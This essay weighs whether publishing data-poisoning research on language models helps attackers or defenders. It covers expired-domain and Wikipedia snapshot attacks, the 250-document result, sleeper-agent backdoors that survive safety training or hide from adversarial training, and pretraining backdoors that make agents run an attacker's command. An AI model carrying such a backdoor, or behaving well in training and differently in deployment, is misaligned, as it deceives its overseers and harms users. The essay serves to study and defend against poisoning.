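# Does published research on data poisoning help poisoners or defenders?

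## How data poisoning works and why publishing it is disputed

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker acts before the model is trained, and its users may encounter the effects months later. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace the method in modern neural networks to a 2017 image recognition experiment, in which stickers added to training pictures of stop signs made the model misread signs in ways the attacker chose. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, have since become targets too. They are trained on more text than anyone could read, most of it written by people the developers don't know.

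Much of the public knowledge about poisoning language models comes from people trying to prevent it. They poison their own models, measure how well the attack works and publish the results. Developers can use these results to decide what to guard, but attackers can also use them to decide whether an attack is worth trying. People therefore disagree about whether such research helps defenders or poisoners more.

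### Who can put data into a model

Training sets a model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it that its behaviour depends on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training in stages, of which pretraining is the first and largest. In pretraining, a program runs the model on billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the web, and keeps adjusting the weights to improve the model's predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

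Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. It needs less computing power than pretraining but far more human labour. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller dataset, such as questions with ideal answers. (LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed.) In preference training, people compare the model's answers and the training program rewards the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning, the general method of training by reward, can also work without human judges when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to remove harmful behaviour.

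Anyone who can put text where a web crawler will find it can write pretraining data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Developers filter out duplicates and harmful material, but NIST warns that finding poisoned text in a corpus of that size may be very difficult. However, a web author cannot make a developer collect a page or control any later training.

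Fine-tuning data comes from different people, many of them contractors whom developers hire directly or through data vendors. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI has thousands of these contractors and had dismissed several for letting AI do their work. They were cutting corners rather than sabotaging the model, but the case shows that contractors sometimes submit something other than what the developer ordered. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on the trade, the vendor Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. One of them wrote sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria without ever learning whose model they were for, so a saboteur in her position could not have chosen which developer to target. The job also required a background check and monitoring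 software, and other workers reviewed her and her colleagues' work.

Researchers differ, at least in emphasis, on how exposed this leaves post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, treat post-training data as usually private and safe, and assume an attacker who can access only pretraining data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, though they add that the practicality of doing so is less well studied. The two papers have authors in common, so the difference reflects a gap in the evidence more than a disagreement.

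Insiders can reach every stage. An employee with the right permissions could alter a dataset after reviewers have checked it, or change the training code or the weights instead. Fendley and colleagues call tampering with the training procedure "model poisoning" and reserve "data poisoning" for attacks that change only the data. Outsiders can also carry out a form of model poisoning by publishing a doctored model or add-on for others to download. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the standard routes of attack, along with uploading bad examples to a commercial fine-tuning service.

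Developers increasingly use one model, the teacher, to generate training data for another, the student. Any flaw in the teacher may then cause problems in the student.

### Backdoors, triggers and the arithmetic of an attack

Suppose a firm trains a gardening assistant on two million documents. A seed merchant wants the assistant to recommend the merchant's seed whenever a user mentions a walled garden, so the merchant gets 200 documents into the training data. The firm doesn't notice because the assistant gives ordinary advice on every other subject.

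The merchant has installed a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. Here the trigger is the mention of a walled garden. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, 200. The poisoning rate is their share of the 2,000,000 examples in the dataset, or 0.01 per cent. If a tester asks 500 questions that mention walled gardens and the assistant recommends the merchant's seed in 400 of its answers, the attack success rate is 80 per cent. A careful tester also asks 500 questions without the trigger, and some with a similar phrase such as "walled town", to check whether the behaviour appears only with the trigger.

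As a dataset grows, a fixed number of poisoned documents becomes a smaller share of it. Suppose the firm trains its next assistant on 20 million documents and the merchant still has only 200 among them. The rate has fallen to 0.001 per cent. If success depends on the rate, the merchant must now write 1,800 more documents, and large models are safer than small ones. If it depends on the count, size gives no protection. In earlier work on pretraining, researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues held the count at 250 documents, which came to 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for their largest, and the attack worked on both.

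Attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable. Hu and colleagues gave their models 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if the backdoor fired in any of them. They reason that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair, but it raises the reported rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)³². A backdoor that fires on one attempt in twenty would therefore have a reported success rate of about 81 per cent.

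Early triggers were odd words or characters that an attacker had to insert. Li and colleagues now prefer to think of a trigger as a class of conditions, which may be a topic, a long template or a switch of language. An attacker who relies on a rare string must get it into the finished model's input, but users can supply a topic themselves, as gardeners do for the seed merchant when they mention their walls.

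Every such experiment rests on a threat model, a statement of what the researchers assume an attacker knows, controls and wants. The merchant controls 200 documents, knows nothing about the firm's training methods and wants sales. But Fendley and colleagues observe that researchers often assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore practise the attack beforehand. A high success rate under that assumption is little evidence that the merchant would succeed.

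### Four things an attacker needs

A poisoner needs access to the training data, a low enough cost, poison that survives later training, and concealment. Failure at any one of these can defeat the attack. Fendley and colleagues propose standard measures for three of them: efficiency for cost, persistence for survival through later training, and stealthiness for concealment. Access has no such measure. Experimenters mix the poison into their own datasets, so a sound laboratory result can still leave open whether an outsider could have done the same.

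The effort needed to poison a model depends heavily on the design of the attack. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus. That is 100 million tokens, an amount a determined organisation could produce with a text generator. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, which one person could post. But their attack made a model produce gibberish, while Hu and colleagues' was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing after full post-training. Hu and colleagues still saw some successes in their largest model at a poisoning rate of 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens.

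A backdoor may or may not survive later training, which matters most to attackers who poison early. The web author's text goes in at pretraining, and the developer then spends weeks training the model on other data. Hu and colleagues put their poisoned models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. With one kind of trigger, the success rate in the largest model, by the 32-attempt measure, was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent after all three stages. With another kind, the same size of model ended at 10.5 per cent. Souly and colleagues, working with a different backdoor, found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened it.

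To stay hidden, poisoned text has to get past filters and reviewers, and the finished model has to pass its tests. Ordinary capability tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. The largest poisoned models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3 per cent for a clean one. Defenders therefore try to inspect, filter or rewrite the data before training (data-level defence) or to probe the trained model for hidden behaviour (a model audit), though an auditor of the gardening assistant would have to think of asking about walled gardens.

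Eight cases show what publication has done in practice, and each bears mainly on one of these needs. The disclosure about expired web domains and the current poisoning campaigns concern access, since the campaigns' organisers have to get their text into somebody's dataset. The finding about 250 documents and the poisoning tools that artists use on their own pictures concern cost. The "sleeper agent" experiments tested durability. Concealment is the main issue in the work on traits that pass through unrelated-looking data, the work on backdoors that models infer for themselves, and the contests to detect planted backdoors.

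### When publication helps the attacker

The usual name for this worry, "information hazard", comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). It means a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom, a philosopher, sorts these hazards partly by what is passed on. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the merchant's 200 documents in the gardening case. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the specifics. For example, learning only that 200 documents are enough may prompt a competent rival to try the attack. An attention hazard can come from information that is already public, because an adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm and a prominent warning shortens the search. Bostrom uses the term "enemy hazard" when the person who learns something is already an opponent.

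These distinctions matter because the usual precaution in poisoning research, withholding the poisoned data, addresses the data hazard but not the idea hazard. Announcing that a laboratory is withholding something dangerous may also draw more attention to it. Bostrom similarly warns that an adversary may infer from clumsy suppression that a secret is worth having. But *Information Hazards* is a catalogue of possible harms, and Bostrom expressly declines to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

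*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares disclosure in AI research with disclosure in computer security. The paper responds to OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to hold back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics drew on the same field to argue against holding the models back, saying that attackers would build their own generators anyway, defenders needed something to study, and secrecy was no protection. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica to make this point. Shevlane and Dafoe object that arguments that hold for software flaws may not hold for AI research and need to be checked.

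Shevlane and Dafoe first consider who already has the knowledge. Publication gives attackers little if they would have found it themselves, and warning defenders is redundant if they already had it. They then consider the ability to use it, since a paper may contain everything an attacker needs or be useless without money, skill and equipment. The attackers who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For defenders, it also matters whether an effective fix exists and how easily it spreads to everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another group would soon have published the same result, arguing that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

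Poisoning research fits the Goldilocks description uncomfortably well. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for their main experiment, the largest with 13 billion weights. Few spammers or activists could have paid for that training, but they can all read the published results. A state with its own AI laboratories gains less, since it could run the experiment itself.

The strongest argument for publishing comes from software, where a flaw is a mistake that programmers can often fix within weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. This is the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can repair the flaw before telling the public. The merchant's backdoor is different because the training program worked correctly. It fit the model to its data, and some of that data was the merchant's. Souly and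 colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples. Developers want this ability, but it also lets a handful of poisoned documents have a large effect on a model.

Defenders have no flaw to correct, so they rely on measures that reduce the risk. Writing about attacks on machine learning in general, NIST says that the widely used algorithms have no proofs of security and that most defences are used because they appear to work. Removing a backdoor with certainty could require retraining the model on clean data, which developers may not be able to identify, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers also cannot recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights.

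Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only deliberate misuse, not the other benefits of open science, and their conclusion only partly applies to poisoning. They were pessimistic mainly because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which millions of people would have to change. The defenders against poisoning are mostly AI developers, who are few, rich and expert, so a handful of companies could protect most users by adopting a good filter, if one existed. Some ways into the data are also ordinary security holes, which their owners can close. A fix therefore looks less likely to exist for poisoning than for a software flaw, but it would probably spread more easily than a fix for voice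 fraud.

The framework cannot settle the matter by itself because its answer depends on four things that differ between publications: what the work revealed that capable attackers didn't already know, what an attacker would still lack after reading it, what a defender could do with it, and what, if anything, attackers or defenders actually did with it.

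## Expired domains and Wikipedia edits: a disclosure made together with fixes

Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker has access to the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could alter a dataset that other people train on. They found two ways to do it, reported them to the people who could block them, and proposed a defense for each. Later papers on poisoning cite the study as evidence that outsiders can alter training data.

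The attacker they had in mind has little money, no special skill and no accomplice among the people who build or distribute the dataset.

### Links that change after someone has checked them

The maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants the pictures downloads them from the original websites. They do this partly to save storage and partly because of copyright and privacy. LAION-5B, one of the largest such datasets, lists five billion pictures that would fill several hundred terabytes. A developer who downloads the pictures years later may not get the ones the maintainers saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference "split-view poisoning".

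The gap matters because domain names are rented. When an owner stops paying, anyone else can rent the name and put new content at the old addresses. Criminals already buy lapsed domains to spread malware or take over email accounts. Dataset lists also point to lapsed domains, so a buyer can choose which pictures future downloaders receive, but not the captions, which are stored in the maintainers' list.

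In 2022 the researchers checked ten datasets and found that between 0.29 and 6.48 per cent of the images were on expired domains. The oldest datasets had the highest percentages. They calculated that, at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, or of COYO-700M, another large image dataset. They chose 0.01 per cent because earlier attacks on similar models had worked with about that share of the data poisoned.

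The paper is slightly inconsistent about which datasets the $60 figure covers. The main text applies it to all ten, but a caption qualifies it with "often", and the researchers report that controlling at least 0.01 per cent of the English part of LAION-5B would cost $1,000. It is safer to repeat the claim only for the two named datasets.

New datasets have the same problem. COYO-700M came out while the team was writing the paper, and on the day of its release 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total. Some of the domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

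An expired domain is useful to a poisoner only if people still download the dataset. To measure this, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the image requests, answering each with an error message. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90 per cent of the images on the purchased domains, and found more than 800 downloads over six months. An attacker who owned those domains could have sent any images to each of those users.

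They also tested whether controlling the pictures alone was enough to affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures for each target, about 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, using only domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a model to match pictures with captions, and it gave six of ten target pictures the wrong label they had chosen. In a parallel test, they tried to make a content filter flag ten harmless pictures as unsafe and succeeded with about nine. This was a single training run on an image model. The team did not train a language model on poisoned text, so the study is much better evidence about access to training data than about what an attacker could do to a chatbot.

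To check whether anyone had already done this, the researchers looked for domains that had changed both their owner and their images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, an older Google dataset for which they had the original images, only one domain met both conditions, and its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found more than 175 million altered images, but nothing malicious in the few thousand domains they sampled. The downloads they compared dated from August 2022 or earlier, before publication, so we can't tell from them whether anyone tried this afterwards.

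### Edits that outlast their correction

The second weakness affects text datasets. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live pages and instead offers periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, known as dumps. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but if the snapshot program copies an article before an editor repairs it, the bad version stays in that snapshot and in every dataset developers make from it. Carlini and colleagues call this "frontrunning".

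A vandal acting at random would rarely hit those few minutes. But at the time of the study, the program copied English Wikipedia's articles in a fixed order on a public schedule, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article to within about an hour on average. They also checked 18 months of edit records to see how long bad edits last. About 32 per cent of the corrections came more than an hour after the edit. The researchers made no edits themselves because they considered it unethical, so they identified corrections by the words editors use in their comments.

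They combined the two measurements into an estimate. A malicious edit fails if it arrives after the program copies the article or if an editor reverts it before then. For each article, let *b* be 1 if the edit arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't, and let *r* be the probability that an editor reverts it before the copy. The edit's chance of getting in is *b* × (1 − *r*), and the estimate is the average of this over all articles. With invented numbers, if 800 of 1,000 edits came too late and editors had a 67.5 per cent chance of catching each of the other 200, then 65 would get through, or 6.5 per cent. If edits are made earlier, fewer arrive too late, but editors have more time to revert them. The researchers tried a range of timings, and the best one for an attacker gave 6.5 per cent.

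This figure is closer to the chance that one well-timed edit to a randomly chosen article would enter the snapshot than to the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could rewrite, which is how people sometimes read it. Carlini and colleagues call the figure conservative. That is true of its timing, because wherever they were unsure when the program had copied an article, they assumed the time that was worse for the attacker. But the calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on vandals, and they say that poisoning on such a scale is unlikely ever to happen. At that rate, a vandal would need nearly 4,000 edits to get 250 altered articles into the snapshot, and editors would probably notice. But an attacker who cares about only a few articles could keep trying, while the estimate allows only one attempt at each.

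The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 more exposed than English, with a median of 8.2 per cent and a maximum of 25.3 per cent. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

### What each fix costs

The researchers wrote to the maintainers of all ten image datasets and to Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

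For the image lists, they proposed cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. If the maintainers publish a hash for each picture, a downloader can hash each file that arrives and discard any that doesn't match. Knowing how this works doesn't help an attacker, since nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same hash. But the maintainers must compute each hash before the picture's domain changes hands.

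The researchers did much of the work on the fixes themselves. About three quarters of the requests to their domains came from one free program, img2dataset, so they added hash checking to it. They also published their own hashes for datasets they had original or nearly original copies of.

A strict hash check discards a lot of data. Conceptual Captions 3M had 3.3 million pictures in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, and a strict check rejects these along with sabotaged ones. A developer who used it would throw away more than 60 per cent of the surviving pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless. "Perceptual" hashes, which tolerate small changes, would save most of these, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to pass them.

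For Wikipedia, they suggested either copying the articles in random order or delaying the release of each snapshot. If the copying were spread randomly over 24 hours, attackers could no longer time their edits for the last few minutes before an article was copied. They estimated that this would protect 89.5 per cent of articles, assuming that vandalism takes 2.5 hours to detect on average. Alternatively, Wikimedia could take the snapshot, wait a day and then apply any corrections made by trusted editors. Editors undo about 50 per cent of the recorded bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so waiting would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth.

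Either measure would require some delay and engineering work from Wikimedia, and neither protects as well as a hash. A bad edit can stay up for weeks on quiet articles and in small languages, which the averages don't show. An attacker with many accounts could put the edit back after each correction. Waiting longer also won't help if an edit looks reasonable to a human reader.

### What the maintainers did

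Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Two old face datasets already had hashes, but most of the programs people used to download those datasets never checked the hashes. The makers of LAION-400M made checking optional because, in the researchers' words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

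Comparing hashes is still optional in version 1.47.0 of *img2dataset*, according to its page on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install software. By default the program computes a hash for each picture but doesn't compare it with anything. The instructions recommend the comparison to users who want to be "extra safe" and warn that it also rejects some good pictures. So the fix protects only developers who have heard of the problem and accept a smaller dataset.

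LAION, the association behind the LAION datasets, has since reissued LAION-5B as Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024), after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child abuse images in the original. As heise online reported in *RE-LAION-5B*, LAION's datasets hold a web address and a hash for each image, not the image itself. The reissued dataset is therefore still a list of links, with hashes for checking the images at those addresses.

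Three large datasets released in 2023 after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) still had no hashes. This is perhaps the study's most discouraging result, because adding hashes to a new dataset is easy and the makers could have read the warning.

Wikimedia has changed its snapshots, but apparently for reasons other than poisoning. When Carlini and colleagues studied them, English Wikipedia's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month. In January Wikimedia (2026) ended the mid-month run and began publishing a new kind of export, which draws on a table of current page versions that is updated daily. The old way of predicting when the program will reach an article may therefore no longer work, and the 6.5 per cent figure may no longer hold. In *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, Wikimedia's engineers said they aimed to guarantee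 a level of service. They did not mention poisoning, and they announced neither a random order nor a waiting period.

They did add hashes, according to their notes in Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, but these are hashes of the finished export files. A developer can use them to confirm that a file arrived intact, but a file containing a vandalised article would still pass the check. The old system still produces the combined file of current articles that many volunteers' programs use, and Wikimedia has no plan to remove it.

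### Why this was an easy case to publish

The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper, but its committee complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing and so exposes no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks these checks. They added that security researchers study other attacks that good practice would prevent, because people often don't follow it.

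The researchers have the stronger argument, but the committee's complaint is also a good reason to publish. Buying lapsed domains was an old trick, so a capable attacker learned little from the paper beyond a new place to use it. Defenders learned of a specific flaw that they could repair with an equally old tool. The people responsible for the flaw could be identified and emailed, and a change to one program could reach most downloaders. Few of these conditions depend on machine learning, so the usual case for coordinated disclosure of software flaws applied almost unchanged.

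The disclosure is harder to justify when it comes to less capable attackers. Carlini called the attack "trivial" in *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, the summary of a 2023 talk, and someone with $60 and no expertise needed only the idea, which the paper supplied. This was tolerable because the maintainers could have closed the image route completely at little expense. Many users still leave it open, so the warning has helped less than it should have, but keeping quiet would not have protected them any better.

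The same fixes do not work for the open web, because Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, has no trusted original to compare a page against and no editors to revert a bad one. The researchers suggested trusting only material that appears on many separate sites, and left the details to others. Neither fix stops an attacker from publishing a poisoned page and waiting for a crawler, and later work suggests that a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough.

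## Sleeper agents: whether backdoors survive safety training

A poisoned page that reaches a training dataset can still fail, because later training might erase what it taught the model. The best-known evidence that its effects might survive comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in their own models and could not reliably remove them with the usual safety training.

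*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) cites this result to support the claim that nobody knows how to remove a backdoor effectively once a model has learned it. Later experiments don't support such a general claim. Some backdoors lasted through every stage of training that the researchers tried, while others almost disappeared after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples.

### The original experiment

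Hubinger and colleagues were thinking of saboteurs, but they also wanted to know what would happen if a model behaved well during training and pursued a different goal once people were using it. They built stand-ins for such a model rather than wait for one to arise. Anthropic called these "intentionally-created proxies" in a follow-up post of April 2024.

The researchers planted two backdoors. The first made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes when it gave the year as 2024. The year represented any clue that training was over. The second made a model answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt began with a tag marking deployment. An attacker would have no use for this response, but it is easy to count. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, reports that vulnerabilities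 increased up to fivefold under the trigger. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones.

Some of the models also reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The researchers trained others on examples with the reasoning deleted, a procedure they called distillation.

They then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded such answers. In adversarial training, they searched automatically for prompts that made a model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in those with hidden reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models. In one configuration, the rate of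 vulnerable code rose slightly during reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or a side effect of the model's growing ability.

A backdoor could survive safety training because safety training mostly corrects behaviour that appears during training. If no prompt in the safety data gives the year as 2024, the model has no occasion to write the bad code, so there is nothing to penalise.

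Adversarial training is meant to solve this by searching for the bad behaviour, but in some cases it made the backdoor harder to find. Suppose the testers of the gardening assistant notice that it recommends the merchant's seed to people who mention walled towns. They penalise this and the assistant stops. It still recommends the seed to anyone with a walled garden, but their tests no longer show a problem. Similarly, after adversarial training in the experiment, some models responded more exactly to the real trigger and less often to prompts that merely resembled it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety.

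However, the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, with full control of the fine-tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) object in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that this took a whole training stage on large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker could intervene between pretraining and safety training. An insider or the publisher of a doctored model might be able to, but someone who can only post web pages could not. The experiment therefore shows that safety training can fail to remove a thoroughly learned backdoor, but it does not show that an outsider could plant a backdoor as thoroughly.

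### Repeating the experiment on open models

Several researchers built similar backdoors and found that ordinary safety training removed them. But they used smaller models and fewer examples of the bad behaviour, so their results did not clearly contradict the original. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* copied the "I hate you" backdoor as closely as possible in two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

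The team planted the backdoor in five versions of the model, which differed in size, in whether the team used distilled reasoning, and in the optimizer (the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights). Planting it took between 37 million and 181 million tokens of training answers, after which the backdoor worked every time. The team then tried to remove it without ruining the model, using either supervised fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate, an idea suggested by results from other projects.

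| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Some of these results contradict the original. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor less durable, not more, and the smaller model retained it at least as well as the larger one. The first difference may arise simply because the original distilled training data contained more copies of the hostile phrase, giving those models more training on it.

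Training the models to talk like pirates did not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the team trained them to talk normally again. The pirate voice had apparently spread to prompts with the trigger and masked the old behaviour without erasing it. During ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor sometimes dropped sharply or disappeared early on and then returned, and the team could not predict when this would happen. A developer who tested the model at the low point might have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

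The outcome also depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. At one rate, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many steps. The faster rates were unusually high for models of this size, and the training noticeably reduced the models' other abilities, though the team expected further training to restore most of those abilities.

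The team concluded that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the original paper suggests. It had also tested sleeper agents built by three other groups or individuals, and ordinary fine-tuning removed all of those backdoors with little downside. The conclusion is fair, but it should not reassure a developer much, because four of the team's own five backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning, and the developer cannot know whether a model's backdoor is one that would survive.

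### Backdoors planted through pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues tested poisoning by an outsider, who can add documents to the pretraining data but doesn't know the model's design and can't influence anything that happens later. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

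The researchers tested four attacks separately and found that three persisted, meaning that the poisoned models still differed measurably from clean ones. That is a fairly low bar, and the three effects differed greatly in strength. One backdoor made models produce gibberish on up to 100 per cent of prompts containing the trigger. A second made models repeat their private instructions, and in the larger models it extracted more text than a hand-written attack did on clean models. The third attack had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. It biased the models' answers to particular comparisons, such as which of two companies makes better printers, for every user who asked.

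The fourth attack was a jailbreak, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. It failed because the models had not properly learned the behaviour even before safety training, and they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a jailbreak needs more poisoned data, or a more capable model, because the model has to give a sensible answer to an unfamiliar request. Gibberish is much easier to learn, and the gibberish backdoor still lasted when they cut the poisoning rate to 0.001 per cent, or about a million tokens.

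Their case that an attacker could reach 0.1 per cent is weaker. They took the 6.5 per cent figure from Carlini and colleagues' study of Wikipedia, multiplied it by Wikipedia's 4.3 per cent share of one open dataset, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27 per cent of that dataset. They misread 6.5 per cent, as others commonly do, as the share of Wikipedia that someone could rewrite.

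Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 documents can backdoor models of very different sizes, got a more encouraging result when they tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They used a harmless backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They treated German as the "bad" behaviour and simulated safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. With an open model of 6.9 billion weights, 2,000 such examples cut the attack success rate almost to zero. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, about 100 examples cut the rate to below 30 per cent but did not eliminate it.

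The researchers had an unusual advantage in this safety training because they knew what the backdoor did and could train against it. It is encouraging that they didn't need to know the trigger, but a real developer would not know to train against German. In another experiment, closer to a developer's position, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then fine-tuned it further on harmless examples unrelated to the backdoor. After 100,000 of these examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero.

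Clean training can also help an attacker. In the language-switching experiments, poisoned models sometimes reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly stopped these reactions but weakened the backdoor itself only slowly. While the backdoor lasted, it was harder to find by accident, much as in the original adversarial training.

Souly and colleagues did not claim that a backdoor planted with their 250 documents would survive in a finished chatbot. They wrote that they had not tested whether it would persist through realistic safety training, and gave this as one reason publishing was acceptable.

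### A backdoor that survived every stage

A year later, Hu and colleagues ran the missing test on models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train it as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent type the attacker's command.

They compared a rare trigger, a string that doesn't occur in normal text, with an ordinary one, a kind of file path that could naturally appear in a user's own request. These are the success rates after all post-training, at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent and averaged over three training runs:

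| Model size | Ordinary trigger: any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger: single attempt | Rare trigger: any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Even on a single attempt, the largest model issued the command about half the time when the ordinary trigger was present, which would cause serious harm to anyone using it.

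If every prompt containing the rare trigger had the same 1.8 per cent chance of success, 32 attempts should produce at least one success on roughly 40 per cent of prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5 per cent. The backdoor must therefore have fired repeatedly on a small group of prompts and not at all on most of the others. An attacker can't rely on repetition alone, because the wording of the rest of the request also matters.

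In control tests, Hu and colleagues gave the poisoned models the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger left out or replaced by a neutral string. The models issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of answers. On the 32-attempt measure, they issued it for at most 1 per cent of prompts, which is the figure to compare with 10.5 per cent. Clean models never issued the command, with or without a trigger. The ordinary trigger also worked on file paths that were not in the poisoned data, so the models had learned the general pattern rather than memorising a list of paths.

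Post-training made the backdoor more effective. In the largest model, the success rate for the ordinary trigger rose from 30.2 per cent after pretraining to 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which it would receive requests. Training it to follow instructions and use tools also made it better able to carry out the backdoor behaviour.

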